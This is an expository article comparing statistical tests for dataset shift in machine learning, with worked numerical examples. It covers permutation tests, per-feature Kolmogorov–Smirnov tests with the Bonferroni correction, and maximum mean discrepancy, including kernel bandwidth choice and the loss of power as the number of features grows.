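# Comparing statistical tests for dataset shift, and using them to check which evaluation set was used

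## What a test for dataset shift decides

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of a reference dataset and the distribution of new data. A distribution describes how often each possible value, or combination of values, occurs in the long run. No one can observe a distribution directly, only a sample, which is a finite number of points from it, such as ten thousand of the photos that the cameras at one site could produce. A test for dataset shift compares a new sample with a reference sample and decides whether a single distribution could plausibly have produced both.

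Statisticians call procedures of this kind two-sample tests, and they are much older than machine learning. The classical ones, such as the t-test of 1908 for a difference between two averages, work on one number per point. In machine learning, they can be used to check whether new data still resembles the data a model learned from. The model's accuracy depends on that resemblance, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of shift tests on image data, that machine learning systems tend to fail silently when it ends.

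### Covariate, label and concept shift

For a program that sorts animal photos into cats, dogs and foxes, each data point has an input x (the photo) and a label y (the right answer). The distribution is over x and y together.

If the site replaces its camera, the photos may come out darker and sharper, but each should still get the label it would have had before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the chance of each label given the photo, stays fixed. If most of the foxes move away, the new sample has fewer fox photos, but those that remain look the way fox photos always did. This is label shift, in which the label shares, p(y), change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. If the people who run the site decide that foxes now count as dogs, the photos stay the same but some of their labels change.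 This is concept shift, a change in p(y|x). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of each: a hospital alters how it collects data, the flu season raises the share of flu patients, and a new guideline changes how findings relate to diagnoses.

The names are not quite stable across papers. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, test "covariate shift" as any change in p(x), whatever p(y|x) does, and they count a change in p(x|y) as a second type of concept shift. Real data can also change in several of these ways at once. To keep the accounts straight they measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero only when two distributions coincide. The total then splits exactly, and it does so in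 two ways:

total shift = shift in p(x) + shift in p(y|x) = shift in p(y) + shift in p(x|y)

A test that uses only the inputs can respond only to the p(x) term, so it will miss a pure concept shift however many photos it gets. Label shift usually shows in the inputs, since fewer foxes means fewer pictures of reddish animals. If both samples have labels, a tester can compare the pairs (x, y) instead and has a chance of catching all of these shifts. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a study from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, accordingly ask for a careful statement of whether a test observes the inputs alone or the inputs with labels.

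### From two samples to a decision

The reference sample comes from a distribution p, and the new sample comes from a distribution q. The null hypothesis is p = q. The alternative is p ≠ q, which covers every possible difference, however slight. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps. The tester first chooses a significance level, usually 5%, and then computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the samples look less alike. Next, the tester converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. Finally, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level.

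In a toy example, four reference photos have brightness 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four new ones have 6, 7, 8 and 9. The test statistic is the gap between the two averages, which is 4 here. If p = q, chance alone determined which four of the eight values landed in the reference sample. There are 70 ways to split the eight values into a first and a second group of four, and only two of them (this one and its mirror image) produce a gap of 4. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, and the test rejects. Swapping the 5 and the 6 changes the data very little, but the gap shrinks to 3.5, which four of the 70 splits reach or exceed. The p-value rises to about 0.057, and the test no longer rejects.

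The calculation of a p-value assumes that p = q, so it is a mistake to read the result as the probability that p = q. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this and related errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds a point that matters for shift tests. The calculation also assumes, for instance, that the sampling went as described and that nobody ran ten analyses and kept the most striking. A small p-value is evidence that at least one of the assumptions, including p = q, is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The paper also warns against confusing the p-value, which the tester computes from the data, with the significance level, which the tester sets in advance.

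A test can report a difference when there is none. The false-positive rate is how often this happens, and the significance level is the highest false-positive rate the design allows. A test can also miss a real difference. Power is how often it detects one, and is defined only for a given difference and sample size. For example, if the true share of foxes falls from 30% to 20%, a standard test for two proportions at the 5% level detects the change about 20% of the time with 50 photos in each sample, and about 95% of the time with 500.

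A test's false-positive rate and its power mean little separately. A test that rejects whenever a twenty-sided die shows a 1 has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, but its power is also 5% against every shift.

### The permutation test

For some statistics there is a formula that gives the p-value. For most of the ones that people apply to images or text there is none that holds at every sample size, and the permutation test takes its place. The brightness example was a small one, with all 70 deals counted. Real samples allow far too many, so the tester draws some at random:

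1. Choose the statistic before looking at the data, and compute it on the two samples as they stand.
2. Pool all the points and ignore which sample each came from.
3. Deal the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, M; 999 is a convenient choice.
5. Count the shuffles, b, whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + M).

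*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any statistic and any sample size. A badly chosen statistic therefore reduces the test's power but doesn't affect the guarantee. For example, the difference in average brightness is nearly useless for detecting a shift that makes dark photos darker and bright ones brighter.

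The two 1s in the formula count the original arrangement as one of the shuffles. Without them the p-value can be exactly zero, and the false-positive rate can then exceed the level, as Hemerik and Goeman (2014) explain in *Exact testing with random permutations*. For example, with 99 shuffles the original statistic beats all the others by luck about once in a hundred tries, and each time the p-value without the 1s would be zero. A tester who needs a threshold of 0.001, perhaps because many tests run side by side, would then get about ten times the intended false positives. Using only "balanced" shuffles, which put equal parts of each original sample into each group, also produces too many rejections. Hemerik and Goeman list this as a known mistake, despite its intuitive appeal.

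Restricting the shuffle can be legitimate when it matches a different null hypothesis. Maia Polo and colleagues test whether p(x|y) has changed by shuffling the sample tags only among points with the same label, so a fox's tag can be swapped only with another fox's. A change in the number of foxes alone then does not count against the null hypothesis.

The shuffling requires exchangeability, which means that if p = q, the pooled points are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do random draws without replacement from a finite collection. Photos from a camera that fires in bursts violate it, because each burst holds ten near-copies of one scene and all ten end up in the same sample. Shuffling spreads them over both groups, which makes the groups more alike than two real samples from the same distribution would be, so the p-value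 comes out too small. Shuffling whole bursts instead of single photos fixes this.

A tester can look for violations of exchangeability by running a permutation test on the order of the points, with the similarity between neighbouring points as the statistic. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in sequences, does this with five statistics, and it adds that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single record. The same record could have come from a process that can only produce those points in that order.

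### Single points and streams

Outlier detection uses similar mathematics to a shift test, but it judges single points. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it too can take the form of a permutation test. The test ranks one new point among the reference points by some score, and the p-value is the fraction of all these points that score at least as high as the new one. If the new point ranks first out of 100, the p-value is 0.01. A shift test does not show whether any individual point is unusual, as Rabanser and colleagues say of their own methods. The two can therefore disagree. When the foxes move away, the distribution shifts even though every photo in the new sample is ordinary. One absurd image among ten thousand is an outlier, but it barely changes the distribution.

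Change-point detection looks for the moment when a data stream changed. A common method slides a window along the stream and runs a two-sample test at each step, comparing the window either with a fixed reference sample or with the stretch just before it. Because neighbouring windows overlap or share the same reference sample, the results depend on one another, and a 5% level for each window does not give a clear false-alarm rate for the whole scan. Pullu and colleagues therefore report how often their scans found the change, how late they found it, and how often they raised an alarm in stretches where nothing had changed. The rest of this account covers batch tests, which compare two fixed samples and lead to one decision.

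### Why not rejecting proves little

A p-value above 5% does not show that the two datasets are the same. In the brightness example with 5 and 6 swapped, the test failed to reject at a p-value of 0.057, but it would be strange to call those two samples alike. With only three photos on each side, there are 20 deals and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level even if one set is pitch black and the other pure white. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that conventional p-values can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

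Larger samples do not solve the problem either, because they make tests sensitive to differences too small to matter. Two real datasets are almost never exactly alike, and a test with a million photos on each side will detect a drop in the share of foxes from 30% to 29.5% nearly every time. Showing that two datasets are "practically the same" requires testing a different hypothesis. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, build tests whose null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at least some margin θ. Rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than θ, with a controlled risk of a wrong rejection. But the user has to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable, in the units of the test's distance, which are often hard to interpret. The better calibrated of their two methods also has less power.

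### What a comparison of tests has to report

Detection rates alone cannot show which test is best, because a test that always rejects detects every shift. The Trendyol study planted artificial shifts in a table of 137.5 million rows and compared five tests. One of them, a feature-by-feature test, had true-positive and false-positive rates that were both 100%. Its statistic reached its maximum everywhere because some columns behaved like identification numbers and the study sampled the reference and new rows unevenly. The most consistent test detected 80.4% of the strong shifts, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

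Careful comparisons therefore also run every test on data without a shift. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this first, drawing both samples from the same normal distribution, at sizes from 25 to 10,000, and checking that each test rejected no more than about 5% of the time. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) compares real handwritten digits with "fake" ones, and then real digits with real digits. It estimates each rejection rate from 75 repetitions, which is enough to detect a false-positive rate far above 5% but not one slightly above it, because a test with a true rate of 5% can easily reject in anywhere from 0 to 10% of 75 runs.

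Even when both rates are known, the ranking depends on which datasets and which kinds and sizes of shift the experimenters chose. In *Maximum-of-Differences Test for Comparing Multivariate K-Sample Distributions* (2026), seven tests all control their false positives, and the one that does best when the averages differ was designed for that case. Sample size also matters, more for some tests than others. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) works out a separate number of points for each of its four tests because no single number suits them all.

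The last choice, and the easiest to overlook, is calibration, which is how each test gets its threshold for rejecting. The threshold can come from a permutation test, a formula, or a fixed cut-off chosen by hand. Another of the Trendyol tests used a fixed cut-off and had a false-positive rate of about 10%, roughly three times that of the leading test. Part of its detection rate came from this looser threshold, and only rerunning both tests at the same false-positive rate could show how much.

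## Testing one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single measurement, such as the brightness of each photo, using a threshold given by a formula. Most datasets describe each point with many numbers, called features, so a tester runs one KS test per feature and then needs a rule for combining the results.

### The largest gap between two curves

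For any value z, let F_p(z) be the fraction of the reference sample that lies at or below z, and F_q(z) the same fraction of the new sample. As z rises, each fraction climbs from 0 to 1 and traces a cumulative distribution curve. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, where "sup" stands for the largest value over all z:

D = sup |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Suppose four reference photos have brightness 4, 5, 6 and 7, and four new ones have 1, 2, 9 and 10. Both samples average 5.5, so a test on the averages finds nothing. The curves differ all the same:

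| z | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_p(z) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F_q(z) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.5, so D = 0.5. This would be overwhelming evidence of a shift with 1,000 photos on each side, but with four it is no evidence, because 54 of the 70 possible splits of these eight values give a gap at least as large.

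D depends only on the order of the values. Replacing every brightness by its logarithm, for example, leaves D unchanged. For this reason chance produces the same spread of D for every continuous feature when p = q, and one formula can serve them all. For large samples of n and m points, the test rejects at significance level α if

D > √(ln(2/α) / 2) × √((n + m) / (nm))

At the 5% level the first factor is about 1.358. With 1,000 points in each sample the second factor is 0.0447, which puts the threshold at about 0.061. With a million points in each, the threshold is about 0.002, so the test rejects if 50% of the reference photos but 50.2% of the new ones are at or below some brightness.

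A shift that affects few points must reach the same threshold. If only 1% of the photos change, the two true curves can differ by at most 0.01 anywhere, however extreme the change is. A gap of that size reaches the threshold only when each sample has about 37,000 points.

Small KS distances can still matter. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (Tonguz and Taschin, 2025) simulates one road intersection in Utah with a learned traffic-light controller. It reports that a KS distance of 0.02 between the training traffic and the new traffic could raise travel times by about 50%. That distance is far below the test's threshold for 1,000 points but ten times its threshold for a million.

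### Ties and categories

The formula assumes a continuous feature, in which two points practically never have the same value. Many real features have many tied values. For example, many pixels are completely black, and many photos contain the same number of animals. Ties leave fewer places where a large gap can arise by chance, so the formula's threshold is too high for such data. This lowers the false-positive rate below 5% and reduces the test's power.

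The effect is largest for a yes/no feature, such as whether the camera's flash fired. D is then the difference between the two samples' shares of "yes" values. If the flash fires for half of all photos, the difference between two samples of 1,000 exceeds the threshold of 0.061 by chance only about 0.7% of the time. A test for two proportions would reject at a difference of about 0.044. A permutation test with D as its statistic recovers most of the lost power, since every shuffle contains the same ties as the data.

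The test is a worse fit for categories without a natural order, because the result depends on how the tester numbers them. Suppose 100 reference photos show 40 cats, 30 dogs and 30 foxes, and 100 new ones show 50 cats, 40 dogs and 10 foxes. If the tester numbers the classes in the order cat, dog, fox, the largest cumulative gap is 0.2, just above the threshold of 0.192 for samples of 100, so the test rejects. If the order is cat, fox, dog, the largest gap is 0.1 and the test does not reject.

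The chi-squared test does not depend on the order. It compares the observed count O of each category in each sample with the expected count E, the count that would result if both samples had the pooled shares:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

In the example, the pooled shares give expected counts of 45 cats, 35 dogs and 20 foxes per sample. Summing over all six counts gives X² ≈ 12.5, and most of it comes from the foxes. If p = q, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of categories. With three categories, the threshold at the 5% level is 5.99, so the test rejects p = q, with a p-value of about 0.002. When some expected counts are very small, the approximation is poor, and a permutation test can supply the p-value instead. Rabanser and colleagues apply the chi-squared test to the class that a trained classifier predicts for each image.

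Tonguz and Taschin also use categorical data, the shares of vehicles in eight traffic movements. They use the KS distance as a measure, not as a test. The formula they print takes the largest difference in any single movement's share, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the categories, but it is no longer a gap between cumulative curves.

### The Bonferroni correction

If a tester runs 32 independent tests at the 5% level on data without a shift, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, α, by the number of tests, K, so the tester reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K.

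The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their separate chances. Each test has a false-positive rate of at most α/K, so the chance of any false positive among K tests is at most K × α/K = α. This holds whether or not the false positives tend to occur together. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, in ways that nobody can specify exactly, and Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because they could not make strong assumptions about such dependence. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses it for a baseline because of its "simplicity and conservative nature".

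The correction raises the gap a single feature must show to be statistically significant. In the table below, 32 is the number of dimensions Rabanser and colleagues reduce their images to in most of their methods, and 3,072 is the number of raw values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

| Features tested | Level per test | Threshold for D, 1,000 points per sample | Threshold for D, 1,000,000 points per sample |
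|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.0019 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.085 | 0.0027 |
| 3,072 | 0.000016 | 0.108 | 0.0034 |

A tester needs about 1.9 times as many points with 32 features, and 3.2 times as many with 3,072, to bring the threshold back down to 0.061. The threshold rises slowly as the number of features grows, and the loss of power depends on the shift, although Pullu and colleagues write that power falls rapidly. A large change in one feature will still exceed the threshold. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), where all ten features drifted clearly, the KS test detected every case in 50 trials, even at the 1% level.

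The Bonferroni correction loses the most power when a shift is small and spread over many features. If each of 32 features shows a gap of 0.07, each p-value is about 0.015 and the corrected test does not reject. Yet if the features are independent, 32 p-values that small would almost never occur together by chance. The corrected test misses this evidence because it uses only the smallest p-value.

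It also overcorrects when features are nearly copies of one another. With 32 exact copies there is effectively only one test, and its false-positive rate is 0.16% instead of 5%. A tester can avoid this by running a single permutation test whose statistic is the largest D over all features. Each shuffle reassigns whole photos to the two samples, which preserves the dependence between features, so the threshold accounts for it, but the tester has to recompute every D for every shuffle.

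### Shifts that leave each feature's distribution unchanged

Testing each feature separately cannot detect a shift that is only in how the features relate to one another, whichever correction is used. Suppose that half of the reference photos are bright and sharp and the other half are dark and blurred. After a camera fault, half are bright and blurred and the other half are dark and sharp. Every new photo is of a type absent from the reference set, but half of the photos are still bright and half are still sharp. The true gap between the old and new distributions is zero for both features, so each KS test rejects no more often than its false-positive rate, however many photos are tested.

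Such a shift can be deliberate. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) consider an attacker who controls one sensor in a network and replays its readings from the day before. The sensor's own distribution stays the same, but its readings no longer fit those of the sensors around it. Kulinski et al. simulate the attack by shuffling one column of a data table, which preserves every value in the column but breaks its link to the other columns.

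Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a survey in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, tested the problem in an experiment on artificial data with two features that change and, by default, three that contain only noise. In the first dataset, the points fill a square that moves diagonally, so the distribution of each of the two features shifts. In the second, the two features follow a normal distribution and their correlation changes sign. In the third, the points fill two overlapping squares, and the whole figure turns by 90 degrees. The second and third changes don't alter the distribution of either feature on its own.

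Each stream had 750 points, with a change at a random point between 100 and 650. The experimenters cut the streams into overlapping windows of 150 or 250 points and, for the KS test, compared the first half of each window with the second. They repeated each setting 500 times. To avoid choosing a threshold, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a window with a change gets a more suspicious score than a window without one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

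On both datasets where only the dependence changed, the KS test's performance was "close to random chance", though the paper plots the AUC values without listing them. Methods that compute similarities between whole points, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), did not have this problem. The default change is hard for any method to detect, because the correlation only goes from 0.125 to −0.125 and each half of a window holds at most 125 points. The experimenters also ran stronger changes, but strengthening the change in dependence cannot help a test that looks only at each feature's own distribution. The experiment confirms that the KS test fails when theory predicts it will. It used datasets that the experimenters call comparably simple, and it does not show how often real shifts change only the dependence.

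Pullu and colleagues found the same failure when they gave each test the inputs and labels together, using artificial streams with a pure concept shift. Per-feature KS tests with the Bonferroni correction missed every change in two of the five families of streams. Their joint tests, which use all the columns at once, detected the changes in all five.

Hinder and colleagues also examined the effect of adding noise features, this time on the moving square, where the KS test does work. They placed the change exactly in the middle of a 250-point window. According to the extended preprint, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), the smallest p-value in windows with a change stayed about the same as the number of features grew. In windows without a change it fell, because each extra feature is another chance of a small p-value, so the two kinds of window became harder to tell apart.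 Dividing the significance level by the number of features restores the false-positive rate, but it makes the threshold stricter for both kinds of window, so the test misses more shifts. The authors advise against per-feature methods when there are many features and false alarms have serious consequences.

A tester who suspects a particular pair of features can add a new feature that combines them. In the camera example, "bright and sharp" describes half of the reference photos and none of the new ones. Checking every pair takes many more tests, since 32 features form 496 pairs and 3,072 features form about 4.7 million, and it would still miss changes in dependence that appear only in groups of three or more. The tester can also run KS tests on random weighted sums of all the features, though Hinder and colleagues caution that this might not work well in practice.

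### Cost and diagnosis

Per-feature tests remain common because they are fast and show which features shifted. A KS test mostly involves sorting the values, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The exact MMD compares every pair of points, so its running time grows with the square of that number. On the Trendyol table, Pullu and colleagues measured a median of 0.07 seconds per comparison for the KS tests and 36.2 seconds for the exact MMD, even though the MMD ran on much smaller subsamples.

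The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of flagging even one unchanged feature to at most 5%, so a tester can act on the list of flagged features. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) considers MMD but uses per-feature tests, noting that tracing a shift to specific features would be more complex with MMD. It also weights each feature by its importance to the model, so a shift in a feature the model hardly uses gets little weight.

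The list contains only features whose own distribution changed, and these need not include the faulty one. In the replay attack, the list would normally be empty. Kulinski and colleagues therefore test whether each feature's distribution given all the other features has changed. This requires estimating how the features depend on one another. They tried one version that uses similar data points and others that fit a model of the whole distribution. The first was slow and relatively inaccurate.

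When a change in the dependence between features is plausible, Hinder and colleagues suggest combining per-feature tests with a method that uses all features jointly. Assigning a significance level of 2.5% to the whole set of KS tests and 2.5% to the joint test keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%, by the Bonferroni argument.

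## Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions. A test based on it uses all the features at once by comparing pairs of whole data points. The MMD measures how much more alike two photos from the same sample are than a reference photo and a new one. This difference is zero on average if p = q, and tends to be positive if the distributions differ.

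### The kernel and the mean embedding

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, where d is the distance between the points and h is the bandwidth:

k(x, y) = exp(−d² / (2h²))

Two identical points score 1. The score falls to 0.61 when the points are one bandwidth, h, apart and to 0.01 when they are three bandwidths apart, so h sets how fast similarity falls with distance. For photos, d could be the straight-line distance between their lists of pixel values.

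Now fix a location z and average its similarity to every point of a sample. For the sample {0, 1}, with h = 1, the average at z = 0 is (1 + 0.61)/2, or 0.80. For the sample {2, 3} it is only 0.07. Repeating this for every z gives a smooth curve that is high where the sample has many points nearby. The same curve for a whole distribution is its mean embedding, and the MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of p and q. With the measure of distance that belongs to the kernel, the square of the MMD comes down to three averages:

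MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here E stands for the long-run average, X and X′ are independent draws from p, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from q. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under p and its average under q, among all functions that are smooth enough as measured by the kernel.

The camera fault that the KS tests could not detect shows up in MMD. Each photo has two features, brightness (1 for bright, 0 for dark) and sharpness (1 for sharp, 0 for blurred). Two reference photos are identical half of the time and otherwise differ in both features, so with h = 1 their average similarity is 0.684. The same holds for two new photos. A reference photo and a new one always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is 0.607. MMD² is therefore about 0.15 instead of zero.

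### Estimating the MMD from two samples

With n reference points x and m new points y, the standard unbiased estimator, as Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) give it in *MMD-FUSE*, is

[1 / (n(n−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (m(m−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference points (i ≠ j), and the second is the same average for the new points. The third term is twice the average similarity between a reference point and a new point, taken over all n × m pairs.

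For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} with the kernel exp(−d²/2), each of the first two terms has a single pair at distance 1, so each equals 0.607. The four cross pairs have distances 2, 3, 1 and 2, and similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135. Their average is 0.222, and the estimate is

0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.77

The estimate leaves out the pairs with i = j because a point always has similarity 1 to itself. Including them would raise the result to 1.16 and make the estimate positive on average even when p = q. Without them, the estimate averages to the true MMD², so it can be negative. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use a variant for samples of equal size that also drops the cross pairs with i = j. It gives 0.60 for these four points, but the two versions hardly differ in large samples.

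A value of 0.77 means nothing until the tester knows what chance produces. Unlike the KS statistic, the MMD has no single formula for this, because the spread of the estimate under p = q depends on both the kernel and p itself. The usual solution is a permutation test. Four points form only three different groupings into two pairs:

| Grouping | Estimate of MMD² |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.77 |
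| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The original grouping has the largest value, but with three groupings the p-value cannot fall below 1/3, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when p = q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. The linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, is not, because its MMD is the difference between the means of p and q, which is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

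With a characteristic kernel, the test's power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow. This doesn't guarantee high power with 1,000 photos. Two distributions can differ so little that MMD² is 0.000001, which is too small to distinguish from zero with an estimate from 1,000 points. For any sample size, there are differences that the test will almost always miss.

A characteristic kernel responds to every feature, including those that never change and only add noise to the distances. Biggs and colleagues point out that a kernel that ignores such features can have higher power in practice, although in principle it cannot detect some differences.

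### Choosing the bandwidth

If the bandwidth is far too small, every point is similar only to itself. With h = 0.1, the largest similarity between any two of the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 is exp(−50), so the estimate is practically zero for every grouping. If the bandwidth is far too large, all similarities are close to 1 and the kernel is nearly 1 − d²/(2h²). MMD² is then approximately the squared difference between the averages, divided by h², so the test can still detect a change in the averages but has little power against other changes.

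The median heuristic sets the bandwidth h to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled samples. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so h = 1.5. Although h depends on the data, it doesn't depend on which sample each point came from. It is therefore the same for every shuffle, and the permutation test stays valid.

The heuristic works well when the shift is about as coarse as the typical distance between points. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove that, for data with many features, the test's power against a change in the averages does not depend on the bandwidth, as long as it is larger than the median heuristic's. This fits the approximation above, since increasing h divides the statistic and its threshold by the same number. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* gives an example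 using artificial data with 768 features and 500 points per sample. With a bandwidth of half the median distance or more, an approximate MMD test detected both a mild and a severe shift every time. With a quarter of the median distance, it detected the mild shift 6.5% of the time and the severe shift 51.5% of the time.

The heuristic fails when the samples differ on a scale much smaller than the median distance. In Liu and colleagues' artificial Blob dataset, both samples form nine clusters with the same centres. The clusters are round in the reference sample, and each is stretched in its own way in the new one. Eight out of nine pairs of points belong to different clusters, so the median distance reflects the spacing of the clusters. A kernel with that bandwidth gives high scores to all pairs within a cluster and is barely sensitive to the cluster's shape.

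### Cost and random Fourier features

Two samples of 1,000 points each form about two million pairs, and two samples of a million points each form about two trillion. The tester can store the similarities and reuse them for all shuffles, but must regroup and sum them again for each one.

Random Fourier features avoid the pairs. The method replaces each point x by a list of R numbers,

z(x) = √(2/R) cos(Wx + b)

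where the rows of W are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/h, and the entries of b are random angles. Each number is the height, at the point x, of a wave with a random direction and frequency. Multiplying the lists for x and y entry by entry and summing gives a value close to k(x, y), and the approximation improves as R grows. An average over all pairs then becomes a product of two averages, so that

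MMD² ≈ ‖average of z(x) − average of z(y)‖²

For n points with K features, the work is proportional to n × K × R instead of n² × K. With a million points and R = 500, this reduces the work by a factor of 2,000. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* claims dramatically less computation than the exact MMD in its main comparison, but it used 500 points per sample and R = 500, where the two expressions are equal. The two versions did reach the same decision in all three scenarios (no shift, mild shift and severe shift).

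On the data without a shift, the approximate statistic was 0.039 and the exact one was 0.000. The paper attributes the excess to the random waves, but the squared length in the formula also counts each point's similarity to itself. Either way, the excess is nearly the same in every shuffle, so it does no harm in a permutation test. With 200 trials per bandwidth, the false-positive rate ranged from 5% to 8.5%, and it rose to 10% with only 50 shuffles. The small number of shuffles cannot fully explain the high rates, because a correctly computed permutation p-value keeps the false-positive rate at or below the test's level with any number of shuffles. The rest must come from chance or the implementation.

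Most other shortcuts, such as using only some of the pairs, reduce power. Ramdas and colleagues find a smooth trade-off between computing time and power, with slower versions of the test detecting more.

### Why power falls as the number of features grows

The MMD had a reputation for working well on data with many features. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that this reputation rests on two mistakes.

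The MMD test can lose power as features are added, because the true MMD² can shrink. An estimation error of 0.001 is small when the true MMD² is 0.1, but it is ten times the true value when that value is 0.0001. The error in estimating the MMD does shrink as the samples grow, at a rate that does not depend on the number of features, but it is a misreading of this theorem to conclude that the test's power doesn't depend on the number of features either.

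The measured effect of the number of features, K, on the MMD test's power depends on how the experimenter shifts the distribution. Suppose that p is a normal distribution centred at zero, with K independent features of variance 1, and q is the same distribution with its centre moved. The experimenter can shift one feature only, by (1, 0, 0, …, 0), or all of them, by (1, 1, 1, …, 1). An influential 2012 paper by Gretton and others, which set out the MMD test, shifted all the features and found that power barely fell with K. An experiment in the appendix of another 2012 paper shifted only one, and power fell quickly. Neither paper gave a reason for its choice.

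Reddi and colleagues call a series of alternatives "fair" if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q stays constant as K grows. They chose KL divergence because it determines how hard it is, in principle, to tell two known distributions apart. In the example, it equals half the squared length of the shift. It stays at 0.5 when only one feature shifts. When all the features shift, it grows to K/2, so each added feature makes the problem easier. In the early experiments where power stayed stable, the shift therefore grew stronger as features were added.

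For the fair version they derive an approximation for the true MMD of the Gaussian kernel:

MMD² ≈ 1 / (h² (1 + 2/h²)^(K/2 + 1))

The median distance is about √(2K) here, so h grows with K under the median heuristic. The table gives the values for this bandwidth and for one fixed at 1.

| Features K | KL divergence, one feature moved | KL divergence, all features moved | MMD², one feature moved, h = √(2K) | MMD², one feature moved, h = 1 |
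|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.0030 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 1,536 | 0.0001 | below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ |

The MMD² falls in proportion to 1/K with a growing bandwidth and exponentially with a fixed one. No bandwidth makes it fall more slowly than 1/K in this example. In simulations, the power fell as K increased at every bandwidth tested, and the same happened when the change was in one feature's variance. With data from the Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked, and a matching kernel, the median heuristic was no longer the best choice, and larger bandwidths gave more power.

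The formulas describe the MMD, not the test's power. Power is not proportional to the MMD, because the random error of the estimate under p = q also shrinks as K grows. Reddi and colleagues concede that their paper does not completely settle the matter. For a shift in the means of independent features, the signal falls like 1/K and the noise like 1/√K, so their ratio falls like 1/√K. A normal approximation suggests that detecting a one-standard-deviation shift in a single feature about 90% of the time takes roughly 100 points per sample with 100 features and 500 with 3,072 features.

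This does not necessarily count against the MMD. The KL divergence measures how hard the shift is to detect for someone who knows p and q, and who would check only the one feature that moved. A tester who doesn't know p and q has to consider every direction in which the average could have moved, and so unavoidably loses some power. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, when features have equal variances and are uncorrelated, the Gaussian MMD is asymptotically as powerful against a change in averages as tests built for such changes, and that no test can do better across all directions.

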